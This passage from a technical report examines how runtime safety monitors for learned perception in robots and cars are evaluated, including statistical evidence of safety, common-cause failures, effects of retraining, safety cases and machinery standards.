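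*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) calculates how far a robot gripper can safely travel when the detected position of a human hand is wrong. It treats the gripper and the hand as spheres that collide when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. Placing the hand too far from the gripper is a more dangerous error than placing it too close, because the robot may keep moving into the hand rather than stop early.

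Tests that count only dangerous misses soon run short of data. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, scored five monitors on road images, including one that raised alarms at random. When they counted every missed object, a simple statistical classifier had a lower safety gain than the random alarms (0.185 against 0.202). When they counted only missed cars standing in the vehicle's path, the classifier had a higher gain (0.0022 against 0.0015). But only about a dozen of the more than 2,000 images contained a dangerous miss, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

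The table for all misses also fails the check described above. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard ranges from 0.396 to 0.475, so the monitors cannot all have been tested on the same errors. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor had the lowest availability cost but caught none of the dangerous misses, yet they conclude that it can improve safety with little loss of availability.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

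Dario and colleagues used the three measures in their April 2026 study of a runway detector. The first monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain (ODD). The second checks the image for out-of-distribution (OOD) properties such as unusual brightness. The third, a box monitor, checks the network's internal values for signs of model error. The last column below shows the calculated safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

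| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position (ODD) | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image (OOD) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Box (model error) | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| Position and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

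Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The box monitor caught about twice as many errors as chance would, but the position and image monitors were hardly better than chance. Adding the image monitor to the other two raised the safety gain by 0.023 and the availability cost by 0.108.

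The three monitors caught the same errors about as often as chance predicts. Their combined gain was 0.097, and three monitors that caught errors independently would have gained about 0.102. Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because the combined gain comes close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. The test counted a detection as correct only if the detector's rectangle overlapped the correct one by at least 70%, so some of the errors were runways that the detector had found but outlined imprecisely.

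The team also made 15 artificially damaged copies of the test set. The position monitor could not react to the damage because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same. Under the strongest brightening, the image monitor cut the residual hazard to zero by rejecting every image, which is no better than switching the camera off. This is why its safety gain of 0.605 and availability cost of 0.395 add up to exactly 1.

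In the thickest fog, the image monitor rejected 95% of images, even though the detector still got 71% of them right. The box monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, caught only 6% to 34% of the errors on the altered copies.

Dario and colleagues consider so many rejections acceptable because such conditions are rare. That may be reasonable, but any overall score then depends on how many of the images show those conditions. If 1% of frames had thick fog, the image monitor's needless rejections in the fog would add 0.007 to the availability cost. If half had it, they would add 0.33. A plant should therefore measure each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs there.

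### How test sets are made

Real failures of a good detector are scarce, so researchers usually create them deliberately. Ferreira and colleagues compare this to fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of a machine to see whether its safeguards respond. To imitate smoke, dirt or a failing sensor, researchers add noise, blur or brightness changes to ordinary images, or use a simulator with adjustable light and weather. To test novel objects, they leave some classes out of the training data and show them to the network later, or take images from another dataset with different classes. To test attacks, they apply a known attack method to the test images.

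An industrial team can also stage scenes in the real cell, for example by asking a colleague to kneel behind a pallet or put on a hooded suit. This uses the plant's own camera and lighting. But staging takes time, every frame needs a label, and nobody can safely act out a stumble into a moving arm, so the most dangerous scenes need a dummy or a simulator.

Held-out classes are harder to use with a detector than with a classifier, because an image can contain several objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found that the usual test sets for detectors include known objects in images that should contain only unknown ones. The usual scores also cover only the objects a detector reports, so they do not drop when it misses an unknown object, which is the most important failure for a robot working near people.

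A monitor may do well on even a well-made artificial test and still be poor at detecting a model's errors. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a small image classifier and 10,000 photographs whose brightness they had changed. They compared a monitor that used features from an autoencoder with one that used features from the classifier itself. The autoencoder monitor was much better at recognising the altered photographs. When both were scored on the classifier's actual errors, the autoencoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184 and an availability cost of 0.304, while the other had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given safety gains of about 0.158 and 0.074, so the autoencoder monitor was only slightly better than chance at detecting errors and the other was no better than chance.

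The ranking of monitors can also depend on whether they are tested on catching a network's errors or on recognising unusual images. In their study of OOD detection, Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and test set. A box monitor named Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unusual images. A plant that chose its monitor from an OOD ranking could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

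Artificial faults also tend to be more uniform than real ones, such as a greasy fingerprint that blurs one corner of the image. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that results depend heavily on which unusual samples the testers choose, and that few studies have verified such detectors for safety-critical use. As a precaution, testers can keep some kinds of fault out of the monitor's development and use them only in the final test. If the monitor does well on blur, which was in its training data, but badly on dirt, which was not, it has probably learned to recognise blur rather than faults in general.

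### Published monitors retested

Developers normally test their monitors on data they chose themselves. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) compares three published monitors on the same 79 test sets, made from traffic signs and small everyday photographs. The monitors were Outside-the-Box; ODIN, which adjusts the image and the softmax scores before applying a threshold; and ALOOC, a network trained to recognise normal images. The test sets included new classes, noise, shifts in the data and adversarial attacks. Overall, the three monitors were no more accurate than one that raised alarms at random.

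The results were also discouraging when *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al.) retested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the plain softmax score. Recognising unusual images better, or matching scores more closely to hit rates, did not reliably help to find errors on familiar data.

Neither retest covers person detectors in a factory, and the 2021 study used a small classifier. Monitors trained on a detector's own mistakes, such as Keser and Knoll's, have since done clearly better than chance in their developers' tests, though an independent retest could still lower those results. The retests do justify including two simple baselines in every evaluation, random alarms at the same rate and a threshold on the network's own score, because a complicated monitor that cannot beat both is not worth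 its computing time.

### When the machine acts on the output

Another weakness of tests on recorded images is that the machine's reaction cannot change the next image. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, using three networks that steer a simulated car. They generated 90 driving scenarios and tested each network twice. A network passed the image test if its average steering error was below 2.5°. It passed the driving test, in which it steered the car, if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

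The two tests disagreed in 41, 57 and 54 of the 90 scenarios for the three networks. In all but two of these cases, the network passed on images and failed on the road. In one scenario, every steering error was below 1°, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre because the errors added up. These counts depend on the limits set for the two tests. The team derived the 2.5° limit from a car drifting for 2.7 s at 30 km/h, and at higher speeds a smaller error is enough to cause the same drift. They also looked for conditions in which the less demanding image test would be sufficient, but found none that predicted agreement with a probability above 71%.

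How far this applies to a robot depends partly on where its camera is. If the camera is on the wrist or on a mobile robot, every movement changes the next image, so errors can build up as they did in the car. A fixed camera above the cell is less affected, but the arm can still move between the camera and a worker. People also react to the robot, for instance by stepping closer when it slows down. A recording made beside a stationary arm doesn't include the effects of the robot's movement or people's reactions to it.

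Tests on recorded frames can overstate a monitor's performance for the same reason. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose detector had to detect a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether detections were consistent from frame to frame, and an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They simulated 53 runs of 220 frames, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

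| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors, counted by frame, with few false alarms. But it prevented only about four of the eight accidents that happened without it, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. A single false alarm early in a run caused every later frame to be lost. A robot that resumes work after a protective stop would lose less time, but how much less depends on how long each stop lasts, which frame counts do not include.

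The accident figures may be too favourable because the simulated car stopped instantly, so an alarm one frame before the collision counted as a success. A robot arm that needs 0.3 s to stop would still hit the person after such a late alarm.

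## How much evidence shows that a monitored robot is safe enough?

The most direct evidence that a monitored robot is safe is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. It takes millions of hours to show this way that a robot meets the failure rates required of its safety functions. Engineers can try to shorten the testing by measuring the failure rates of the detector and the monitor separately and multiplying them, but this can make a robot look far safer than it is.

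### Hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that none occurs in T hours is e^(−λT), so the higher the rate, the less likely a failure-free run becomes. Engineers commonly take as an upper limit the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this is the rate at which λT = 3:

95% upper limit = 3 ÷ T

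To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of PL d, a manufacturer needs 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night collect 876,000 hours a year, so this takes about 3.4 years. If one dangerous failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years. The PFH_D bound of Thumm and colleagues avoids the wait by replaying failures in simulation, so it is reliable only to the extent that the simulation matches the workplace.

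How much the hours show also depends on how the testing is done. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) set two conditions for statistical testing of safety software in nuclear plants and aircraft. Situations must come up in the test exactly as often as in real use, and the testers must have a sound way to tell whether the system responded correctly. A robot cell can easily fail the second condition, because if the detector misses a worker who steps away in time, nobody is hurt and the miss may go unrecorded. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. Showing that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

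### How many misses a monitor must catch

Similar arithmetic applies to a monitor. If it catches a share c of the detector's misses, the probability that it catches n independent misses in a row is c^n. For c = 0.99, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299:

0.99^299 = 0.0495

A plant can claim with 95% confidence that its monitor catches at least 99% of misses once the monitor has caught 299 out of 299. If the monitor lets one through, it must catch 472 out of 473 to support the same claim.

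There are far fewer independent misses than bad frames. The 200 bad frames in the earlier test example could come from eight one-second gaps, and catching all eight would show only that the monitor catches at least 69% of such gaps.

If ten people an hour walk into a robot's workspace and the detector misses one in 1,000 of them, it will miss one person every 100 hours on average. A single cell would then need 29,900 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous operation, to produce 299 misses. Ten cells would need about four months. Staging difficult scenes is faster, but 299 misses staged in welding smoke would show only that the monitor works in those conditions.

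### When the detector and the monitor fail together

Take the same detector, which misses one person in 1,000, and a monitor that let one miss in 100 through in its own tests. If the two fail independently, both fail for one person in 100,000:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

Now suppose that half of the detector's misses have a cause, such as glare, that blinds the monitor too. The monitor catches none of these and 99% of the rest:

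0.001 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.000505

This is about one in 2,000, fifty times worse than the first result. Improving the monitor would barely help, because even if it caught every miss in the other half, the result would still be one in 2,000. Even if shared causes account for only 1% of the detector's misses, the combined failure rate is double what it would be if the failures were independent.

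There need not be an obvious shared cause. Littlewood and Rushby report that in careful experiments, even independently developed programs could not be relied on to fail independently. The explanation is that some situations are harder than others for everybody. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that channels A and B fail in a given situation, and p_A and p_B are their averages over all situations, then:

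P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both the detector and the monitor. For example, say one scene in 100 is smoky. The detector misses one person in ten in smoke and none in clear air, which is one in 1,000 overall. The monitor would let a miss through in half of the smoky scenes and in 0.5% of the clear ones, which is about one in 100 overall. Even if the two fail independently in smoke, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all cases, again one in 2,000.

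This problem can affect real monitors. The York monitor that Vardal and colleagues describe takes the same inputs as the network it monitors. Fraunhofer IKS tried a second person detector as a monitor, and it reacted to at most a fifth of the images in which the first detector had missed someone.

Multiplying is correct if engineers measure the monitor on the misses that this particular detector makes in operation, in the proportions in which they occur. The measured share then already includes the effect of shared causes. But collecting enough misses again takes too long. If the detector misses once every 100 hours and the target is one dangerous failure in a million hours, the monitor may let through only one miss in 10,000. Proving that takes about 30,000 misses, all caught, which means 3 million hours of operation.

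### A channel that may be perfect

There is one case in which multiplication is safe without any knowledge of the covariance. Littlewood worked on it in the early 1990s for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could credibly claim that so much code had no faults. Its requirement was to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might claim that its design has no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Their argument runs as follows:

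1. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if the complex channel A fails and the simple channel B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's design either has a fault or it doesn't, and this is the same on every demand. Knowing that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on a particular one.

The probability that both fail is then at most p_A × p_B, where p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for causes common to both channels, such as a mistake in the requirements:

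P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

If p_A is one in 1,000, p_B is one in 100 and C is one in 100,000, the bound is two in 100,000. Lowering both p_A and p_B to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but C would keep the bound at about one in 100,000.

For a monitor that continuously watches a working system, the corresponding bound is a rate:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

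F_A is the failure rate of the working system, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures in anything the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. If a robot's detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and P_B is one in 10,000, F_A × P_B is one in 10 million per hour. But if the detector and monitor depend on the same camera, and something blinds it unnoticed once in 100,000 hours, M alone is ten times the PL d limit.

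This argument does not work for learned monitors. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and learned monitors regularly fail in their developers' own tests. P_B is then 1, so the bound is the same as it would be without a monitor. Any claim that the monitor makes the robot safer has to be based on its measured coverage.

It is easier to show that a monitor works correctly if it checks a written rule, because software can generate a provably correct program from a formal rule. But the rule itself may still be poorly chosen. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the cockpit displays. The aircraft was in a succession of stalls and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the roll-rate limit was a poor sign of a fault. Littlewood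 and Rushby therefore treat how well a property matches the event it stands for as a question of reliability, which engineers have to measure. In a robot cell, a program could correctly check that detected people do not vanish and still raise no alarm for a worker whom the network has never detected.

The best candidate for a possibly perfect channel is the separate safety layer, in which a laser scanner and a simple controller stop the robot when anything enters a zone, without having to recognise what it is. The bound would also have to include hardware failures, which Littlewood and Rushby leave out for simplicity, and cases where the scanner's beam cannot reach a person.

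The numbers also remain judgements. An assessor who sees channel A fail in tests may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, and so lose confidence in channel B too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand...*, but the assessor's beliefs about the two channels are still dependent.

### When the detector is retrained

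A monitor's coverage depends on which errors the detector makes, so it can change even when the monitor stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 100 people in a given period, 90 in smoke and 10 behind pallets, and the monitor catches all the misses in smoke and none of the others. Its coverage is 90%, and 10 misses get through. The plant then retrains the detector on smoky images. Over the same length of time, the detector now misses 10 people in smoke but, as a side effect, 15 behind pallets. Its total misses have fallen from 100 to 25, but the monitor's coverage has dropped to 40% and 15 misses get through.

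Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli observed this effect in a road-traffic simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They saved five versions of a network as it learned to drive a car. A separate monitor, which used LiDAR and no machine learning, could trigger emergency braking. They ran each version on 2,400 test scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the trips with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before each crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth.

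| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four kinds of traffic, the fifth version was safer than the second when each drove without the monitor, but crashed more often when each drove with it. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be chance. Predicting the fifth version's crash rate from the monitor's coverage on the second would have given an average of 0.107 crashes per km instead of 0.174.

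The simulated car drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their figures to carry over to real vehicles. Their result still proves that the effect can happen, so a safety case can't assume that it won't. It happened even though the monitor had its own sensor. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that the combination of learned part and monitor needs a new quantitative assessment whenever the learned part changes. A learned monitor that reads the detector's hidden layers has a further problem, because retraining the detector changes the values the monitor reads.

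More recent work on assurance agrees. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from October 2025, advises that when the data drift far enough that the model needs retraining, engineers should also retrain the OOD detector and revise the safety case. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of networks that predict how a scene will develop, states that a successful adaptation "is not evidence that safety survived the update". It recommends testing each change on a frozen set of scenarios, introducing it gradually and keeping the old version ready to restore. A frozen set is good for checking whether old errors have returned, but it is less likely to expose new ones, so engineers also need to test the monitor on new scenarios.

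Retraining also restarts the count of failure-free hours, unless somebody can show that the old hours still apply. If a plant updates its detector every three months, a hundred robots collect only 219,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, that supports an upper limit of about 14 failures per million hours.

### Hazard analysis of a warehouse robot

Before testing anything, engineers need to know which failures would be dangerous. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), a talk at an MIT workshop, gives an example from Amazon Robotics. The robot carries goods among people at up to 2 m/s, and a network combines data from its LiDAR and depth camera. The analysis uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which looks for commands that are dangerous in a particular context, even if every component works as designed.

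One line of the analysis starts with a loss, a worker injured or killed by the robot. The hazard is that the robot touches a worker or comes too close. The unsafe control action behind it is that the motion controller issues no stop command although a person is within braking distance. Negri then lists scenarios that could lead to this:

- Another robot drives past and blocks the LiDAR's view for 67 ms, just as somebody steps into the gap.
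- Staff wear yellow vests that differ from the clothing in the training data.
- The LiDAR's signal weakens gradually, and no alarm reports it.
- The lighting changes from a warm to a colder white, and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months.

Only the weakening LiDAR involves a deteriorating part, so a conventional search for broken components could easily miss the others. Another unsafe action on the list is restarting too early, when the network's confidence has recovered but the person is still 0.8 m away.

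Negri uses these scenarios to derive eight requirements, each with a pass mark, and a "runtime safety supervisor" to help meet them. The supervisor watches for unusual inputs, drift, delays and failing sensors, and can slow or stop the robot. Clear pass marks make the requirements easy to check and to question. One requires the network to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, which would allow 1,000 missed hazards. Another requires the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s within 2 s of an unusual input or drift. The 2 s limit is quick enough for a lighting problem that develops over months, but too slow if the network misses a worker 3 m ahead, because a robot moving at 2 m/s could cover nearly 4 m in that time.

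The planned trials would not show that the robot is safe enough either. A 30-day pilot with ten robots gives at most 7,200 hours, so even a perfect result would only show a rate below one in 2,400 hours. The six-month field trial with 120 robots would give about 526,000 hours and, at best, a limit of roughly six in a million per hour, which is still too high for PL d. Negri counts the new design as meeting all eight requirements, but neither trial had been scheduled as of March 2026.

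Negri considers fleets of more than a million robots. In three hours, such a fleet would accumulate 3 million hours of operation, so rare failures would show up quickly. But at a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet would also average one every hour. A rate that is acceptable for a single cell may be unacceptable for the fleet, and after deployment this would be discovered through accidents.

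### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case connects the hazard analysis to the test results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method from the University of York named AMLAS for building one around a learned component. Their running example is a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The method has six stages, and each adds claims and evidence to the argument:

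1. *Scope.* Engineers describe the component and its surroundings and give it a share of the system's safety requirements. The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 m.
2. *Requirements.* They translate this into a score that developers can test, and list the rain, fog, glare and other conditions in which the network must reach it.
3. *Data.* They check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses pictures taken in Germany, so they remove signs that do not exist on British roads.
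4. *Learning.* The developers record why they chose the model and its settings.
5. *Verification.* Independent testers try the network on data that the developers have not used, with many difficult cases.
6. *Deployment.* Engineers repeat the tests on the computer in the vehicle, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse, and plan how to monitor it in use.

The method makes gaps in an argument easier to find, but engineers still have to choose the right numbers. For example, requiring a detector to find a worker in 95% of frames would be a poor choice for a robot cell, because it could miss a worker for one second of a 20 s visit and still pass.

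The October 2025 review, which shares two authors with the AMLAS paper, calls for measurable requirements on monitors as well. Developers can work towards a stated false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, but not towards "a robust OOD detector". Like Guérin and colleagues, the review warns against treating every unusual input as a failure. In a safety case, an OOD alarm is instead a sign that the robot may have left its operational design domain, and the safety argument holds only inside that domain.

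The table below traces one hazard through such a case for an unfenced robot arm. The figures are invented and are based on the detector and the ten entries an hour described earlier.

| Link | Content | AMLAS stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The moving arm strikes a worker whom the detector has missed | Input to stage 1 |
| Robot requirement | At most one such failure in a million hours | Input to stage 1 |
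| Detector requirement | Misses at most 1 in 1,000 people who enter | 1 and 2 |
| Monitor requirement | Raises an alarm for at least 99% of misses, within 0.4 s of the person becoming visible | 1 and 2 |
| Test | 299 independent misses by this version of the detector, all caught in time on the cell's own computer | 5 and 6 |
| Field data | Every entry that the laser scanner registers, compared with the detector's and monitor's logs | 6 |

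AMLAS deals with one learned component at a time, so a learned monitor also has to go through the six AMLAS stages. The 0.4 s comes from the separation formula and is acceptable only if the cell has room for the 1.87 m separation it requires.

If the detector and the monitor both meet their requirements, the detector misses somebody once in 100 hours and the monitor fails to catch one in 100 of those misses. That leaves one uncaught miss in 10,000 hours, which is still 100 times too many, so the scanner has to provide the rest of the reduction. If the probability of a dangerous fault in the scanner's design is one in 1,000, the bound for a possibly perfect channel gives one failure in 10 million hours, plus the scanner's hardware failures and anything that defeats the scanner and the camera together, such as thick smoke.

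Engineers can also use the scanner to collect field data. Whenever it registers a person, the logs should show that the detector had reported them or that the monitor had raised an alarm. Ten cells run 87,600 hours a year, so engineers should find at most about nine cases with neither. Twenty would be strong evidence that the detector or the monitor no longer meets its requirement. Somebody has to check on video whether each entry was a person or a trolley, and the comparison cannot reveal a worker the scanner also missed.

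An average over all these entries can hide conditions in which the detector often misses people. Suppose 9,900 people enter in clear air, with one miss, and 100 enter in smoke, with nine. The detector meets its requirement of one miss in 1,000 entries overall, but misses 9% of people in smoke. If the plant doubles its welding, and twice as many people enter in smoke, the number of misses will nearly double although the detector is the same. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore proposes keeping a separate record for each combination of conditions and weighting the records by how often each combination occurs. When the system is unsure of the conditions, it divides each observation between the records. If it estimates a 70% chance of smoke, the observation counts as 0.7 towards the smoke record and 0.3 towards the clear-air record.

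Each record also carries a measure of how little is known:

uncertainty = W ÷ (n + W)

Here n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a yes-or-no outcome. The uncertainty is 29% after five observations and 2% after 100. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector trained on road images. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each set of conditions, so someone still has to identify the conditions that affect that rate.

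Statistical testing requires situations to occur as often as they do in real use, but engineers following AMLAS deliberately fill the verification data with difficult cases. The raw pass rate on that data therefore does not estimate the failure rate in the plant. Recording results separately for each condition also lets engineers weight them by how often each condition occurs in the plant.

Field data can show that the original list of hazards was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that, in clinical use, could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the developers had to return to the first stage. Paterson and colleagues consider it an open question how to build monitors that keep checking whether the requirements and the evidence still hold.

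## What do safety standards and the law ask of AI perception and its monitors?

Besides getting good test results, a manufacturer has to show that its robot meets published requirements before putting it on the market. Most of these requirements are in international standards, which a machinery law backs in Europe. As of December 2026, the machinery standards set targets that a neural network in a safety function would have to meet, but they contain no agreed method for showing that it meets them.

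### More than a failure rate

ISO 12100 explains how to assess the risks of any machine. ISO 13849-1 covers the control systems that reduce those risks, and ISO 10218 applies both standards to robots, with one part for the robot itself and another for the finished cell. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required, by default, performance level (PL) d and an architecture in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition makes the functional safety requirements more explicit. Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS find that the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on how to meet them.

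PFH_D is only one part of a performance level. ISO 13849-1 also looks at:

- **Architecture category.** In Categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the safety function. Category 2 adds equipment that regularly tests the working channel. In Category 3 no single fault may disable the function, which in practice usually takes two channels. Category 4 must also withstand a build-up of undetected faults.
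- **Time to dangerous failure.** Each channel must run for at least 3 years on average before it fails dangerously.
- **Diagnostic coverage.** This is the rate of dangerous failures that the system detects, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Below 60% it counts as none, and from 99% as high.
- **Common causes.** A checklist awards points for measures such as separating the channels or using different technologies. Categories 2 to 4 need at least 65 points out of 100.
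- **Software.** Developers must write a specification, trace the design back to it, review and test the result, and control every later change.

A run-time monitor can have high diagnostic coverage and still let through too many misses for even the lowest grade, PL a. The monitor in the earlier safety case catches 99% of misses, which would count as high coverage, but it lets one through every 10,000 hours, just outside PL a. The standard's coverage bands suit hardware that runs for at least 3 years, or about 26,000 hours, between dangerous failures.

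Diagnostic coverage concerns components that break, such as a faulty memory chip or a loose cable. But when a network misses a kneeling worker, every component is working as designed. Safety engineers treat this as a systematic failure, which the standard addresses through careful specification, design and testing.

The monitors that best fit the standard are therefore simple checks on the equipment. A timer can detect late frames, and another check can detect a frozen image. Two computers can also run the same network on the same frame and compare the results. All of these checks can count towards diagnostic coverage, and none needs machine learning. However, comparing the results won't reveal a person the network has missed, because both computers will make the same mistake.

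A learned monitor does not automatically provide the second channel that Category 3 requires. If it runs on the same graphics card as the detector, one fault can stop both. Moving the monitor to a second computer solves that problem, but both still depend on the same camera. The separate computer would earn points on the checklist for common-cause failures, but the checklist cannot measure how often glare or smoke makes the detector and the monitor fail together.

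IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, raises the same difficulties. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and for functions that run continuously, SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d. It too separates random hardware failures, whose rate engineers calculate, from systematic ones, which they try to prevent through a controlled process. The software part of that process starts from a specification, but a network that has learned from examples what a person looks like has no complete specification.

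### Guidance written for AI

The ISO and IEC technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI systems. India adopted it without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can follow existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no sufficient methods are known. A separate scale describes how the AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to being too well separated from the safety function to affect it.

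For AI that cannot simply follow existing standards, the report describes several architectures. One uses a detection mechanism to switch away from the AI when something is wrong, which is the role of a run-time monitor. Another uses a supervision function to keep the system within safe limits, much as a laser scanner and safety controller do around a robot. The report also covers redundancy with diverse components and designs that rely on statistical evaluation. It warns that a model which keeps learning in use undermines its own verification, because its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested.

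TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Manufacturers are to use it together with existing standards, so it would not exempt a learned detector from ISO 13849-1. Part 3 will give worked examples. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

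Carmakers are further ahead. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out a development process for machine learning, and other industries have begun to borrow it.

### A person detector for a production hall

Kurzidem and colleagues applied the ISO/PAS 8800 process to their detector, which has to distinguish people from driverless vehicles. The process runs through requirements, data, architecture, evaluation and corrections, then repeats until there is enough evidence for a safety argument.

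The main requirement from the team's risk assessment was that a forceful collision between the arm and a person must be improbable. The network therefore had to miss people rarely enough to meet PL b, which requires less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and is ten times less strict than PL d. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a network in advance, because nobody can specify exactly what a person looks like. The training data have to serve as the specification instead, and the operational design domain determines what those data must cover. It includes dust, lighting, hidden areas and human movement, with limbs moving at up to 2 m/s.

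To collect data, the team set up a laboratory like a production hall, with three ceiling cameras recording colour and depth from different angles. They looked for scenes in which common detectors struggled, then recorded more of them. They warn that accidental patterns in such recordings can mislead a network. For example, if all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from the night, the network may learn to classify them by the lighting.

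The architecture combines publicly available object detectors with a motion detector that uses no AI. If someone is in a pose the object detectors do not recognise, the motion detector can still detect their movement. But it cannot by itself distinguish a person from a driverless vehicle, so an arm that stopped for every movement would lose the main advantage of the object detectors. The motion detector may also miss someone who is crouching and keeping still.

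The evaluation used 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people. The network missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. The test set deliberately included hidden people and unusual clothing, so the rate in an ordinary plant could be much lower. To reach PL b, the team proposed combining several frames:

0.2518^9 = 0.000004

This is below 0.00001, the PL b limit, so they conclude that nine consecutive frames are enough if the errors in them are independent.

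The calculation wrongly compares a probability for each group of nine frames with the PL b limit, which is a rate per hour. If ten people an hour approach the arm and the network has nine frames to find each of them, it will miss about 4 people in 100,000 hours, four times the limit. By the team's reasoning, a detector that misses a quarter of the people in its test could meet PL e, the strictest grade, with twelve frames.

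The requirement that errors in different frames be independent is an even bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state this condition explicitly, but they also show two errors that violate it. The network misses a person bending down to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box, and both errors can last for many frames. If one person in 1,000 is in a pose that the network never recognises, the true failure probability is at least 250 times the calculated one, however many frames the system combines. Waiting for the ninth frame also takes 0.8 s at ten frames a second, which again adds about 2.1 m to the separation distance.

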